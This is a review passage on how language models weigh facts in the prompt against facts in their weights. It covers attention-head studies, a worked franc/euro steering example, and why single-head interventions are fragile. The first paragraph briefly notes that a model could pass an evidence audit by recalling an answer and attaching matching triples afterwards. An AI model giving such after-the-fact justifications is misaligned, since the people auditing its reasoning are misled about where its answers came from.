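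Some audits check only whether the displayed evidence is enough to support a result. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of 21 financial findings came with sufficient evidence, while the other two lacked trading-volume data. This kind of check catches incomplete explanations, but a language model could pass it by recalling an answer and attaching suitable triples afterwards.

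### Inside the network

The tests so far change a model's input and observe its output, while other researchers look for the parts of the network where a fact in the prompt competes with one in the weights. Much of this work concerns the parallel attention heads in each layer. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which some heads mainly carried remembered facts and others mainly carried facts from the prompt. The same review describes *ReDeEP* (2025), which traces errors to two failures: heads that should copy from the text lose the information, and the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector between attention steps, add too much from memory.

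Researchers can test whether a head matters by strengthening or weakening its output while the model answers. Suppose the prompt gives the French franc as France's currency. A context head adds 3 to the score of "franc", a memory head adds 4 to the score of "euro", and the scores are otherwise equal. The model answers "euro". If we halve the memory head's output, it adds only 2 to "euro" and the answer becomes "franc", even though the prompt and stored weights are unchanged.

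Control of this kind has proved fragile. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. In the invented case, the head we weakened might support "franc" in a slightly different prompt, and weakening it would then push the model back towards "euro". Li and colleagues also found that the effects of interventions don't necessarily add up. If weakening one head moves the scores by 2 and weakening another moves them by 1, weakening both may not move them by 3. They proposed a method that makes steering more robust, but their results are evidence against relying on a single head.

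Plain instructions currently have better evidence as a way to steer models, at least those that obey them well. However, an instruction to trust the supplied facts applies to every triple in the prompt, including the wrong ones.

A full explanation of how a model chooses between its sources still looks distant. Even if a network inspection tool indicated that "Euro" came from the triple and not from memory, someone would have to change the triple and check whether the answer changed accordingly.
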